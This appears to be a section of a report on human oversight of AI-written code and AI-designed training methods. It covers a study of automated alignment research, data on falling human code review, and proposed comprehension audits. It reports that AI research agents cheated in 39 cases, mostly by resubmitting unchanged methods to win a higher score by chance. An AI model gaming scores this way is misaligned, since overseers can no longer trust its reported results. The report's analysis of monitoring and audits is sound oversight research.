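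If the random choices are fixed in advance, the code and the pictures determine every weight. This lets people reproduce the network but, as with Rule 30, doesn't let them foresee its behaviour. The same problem applies to more serious questions about a language model, such as whether it will tell the truth under pressure.

Reading the procedure can still show which behaviour the loss rewards, or that someone included test questions in the training data by mistake. But a lab that hears "all of it is readable code" may feel falsely reassured about the trained model. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand code, as the Java experiment showed, and reviewers can miss a deliberate flaw in readable code.

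### Training methods written by AI agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used an arrangement close to the code-only rule. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. Each method was a self-contained program that trained a small model for about 30 minutes and returned the new weights. A separate evaluator then tested the trained model.

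Before training, the agent also had to write a short paper on the method's motivation, loss function, data and settings. The system froze this paper before any results came in, so the agent could not make up a better reason for the method afterwards. Another copy of Claude compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This addresses one of the main problems with AI-written summaries, although the checker is also an AI system.

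The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and their papers let the researchers see what kinds of methods these were. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers that didn't give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the evidence that the methods worked came from testing the trained models. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. A selection of the leading methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

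Another Claude model rated the methods as increasingly complex over the course of each search. Later methods also scored better, but among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. Some of the added complexity may therefore have been unnecessary, as it was in the evolved models of learning.

The researchers say the agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Even reading all 1,601 programs, at half an hour each, would take one person about 20 working weeks. Claude read every program before the system ran it.

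A later check found cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Someone who read only the resubmitted program would see nothing wrong, but comparing its code line by line with earlier programs would reveal the copy, even to someone who didn't understand the method.

The project also shows why a rule about code would have to cover data. About 74% of the methods used text that the target model generated, which a reader can't see in the program. In a separate experiment, an agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could create only training data, not new training methods. Its best solution used about 2,400 short examples and raised the model's score on an automated alignment test to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. A person could read all the examples in about 40 hours, at one a minute.

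### How much of the code do people read?

Requiring results to be readable helps only if someone reads them. Several companies have published data on how much code AI systems write, but we can learn less from the data about how much of that code people read.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code in May. That figure leaves out many experimental scripts. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change. In a test on past code, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company gives no figure for how much of the code people still read.

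*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured review more directly. It studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Output meant pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests per month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Part of the rise would probably have happened anyway, and the paper's main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46.

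Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so people still reviewed more of them than before. But the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments. We can't tell how carefully these reviewers read the code, since someone may study a change closely and have nothing to add. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, though this measure misses many defects. The company also makes customer-support software, and a subtle mistake in a training method might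 be much harder to notice than a broken feature.

Public projects also show signs of less thorough review. Bodkin and colleagues studied code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines in reviewed changes had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level where there was evidence of AI use, and to 46% elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined a different set of projects and found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

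### Half a million lines in 11 days

One project shows how programmers can come to trust code they could not have read in time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, and the finished change added more than a million lines.

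A person reading ten lines a minute for eight hours a day would need about 208 working days to read a million lines. At its fastest, Claude wrote around 1,300 lines a minute, so it would have taken 130 such readers to keep up. Instead, at least two copies of Claude looked for mistakes in every change, and Bun's existing tests, with about a million individual checks, compared its behaviour with what the developers expected. Sumner read the translation guide and monitored the agents' output. When he found a problem, he usually changed the instructions and had Claude redo the work.

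The new code appears to have reached users quickly. In July, the programmer Simon Willison found a version number of Bun that had not yet been released and the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Willison (2026) concludes that the translation was already running on millions of devices.

Sumner's project was a favourable case for working without human readers, because people had written the original program, the translation followed it file by file, and the tests already existed. A new loss function has no original to compare it with, and a test suite can't list everything that a model trained with that function should do. The project therefore shows that people can sometimes skip reading the code, but not that they can do so in AI research.

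### Pressure to stop reading

Reading code carefully takes time, so a lab that skips it gets results sooner. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote a pseudonymous colleague of his, who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are only two people's impressions, but they suggest that a lab could formally keep the code-only rule while its staff gradually stopped reading the code.

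Comprehension audits are meant to catch this. Auditors would choose a piece of research and call a meeting at short notice, so that staff had little time to catch up on code they had never read. The people responsible would have to answer every important question between them. If they failed, the lab would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show they understood it.

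Auditors would check only a sample. If staff would fail on a fraction *f* of all projects, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

```
1 − (1 − f)^n
```

A 99% chance takes 17 audits if *f* is 25% and 90 if *f* is 5%. Random audits could reveal that people at a lab have widely stopped reading, but they are a poor way to find one bad method. If one of the 1,601 training methods had a serious flaw, 90 random audits would have less than a 6% chance of even selecting it.

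No lab has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that has no power to stop a release. They expect competition to push labs to weaken the audits over time, and think an outside requirement on all labs would be the best protection. A code-only rule would face the same pressure, but it is easier to enforce in one respect, because an auditor can check whether a lab has accepted a file of weights much more quickly than whether anyone understands the code.
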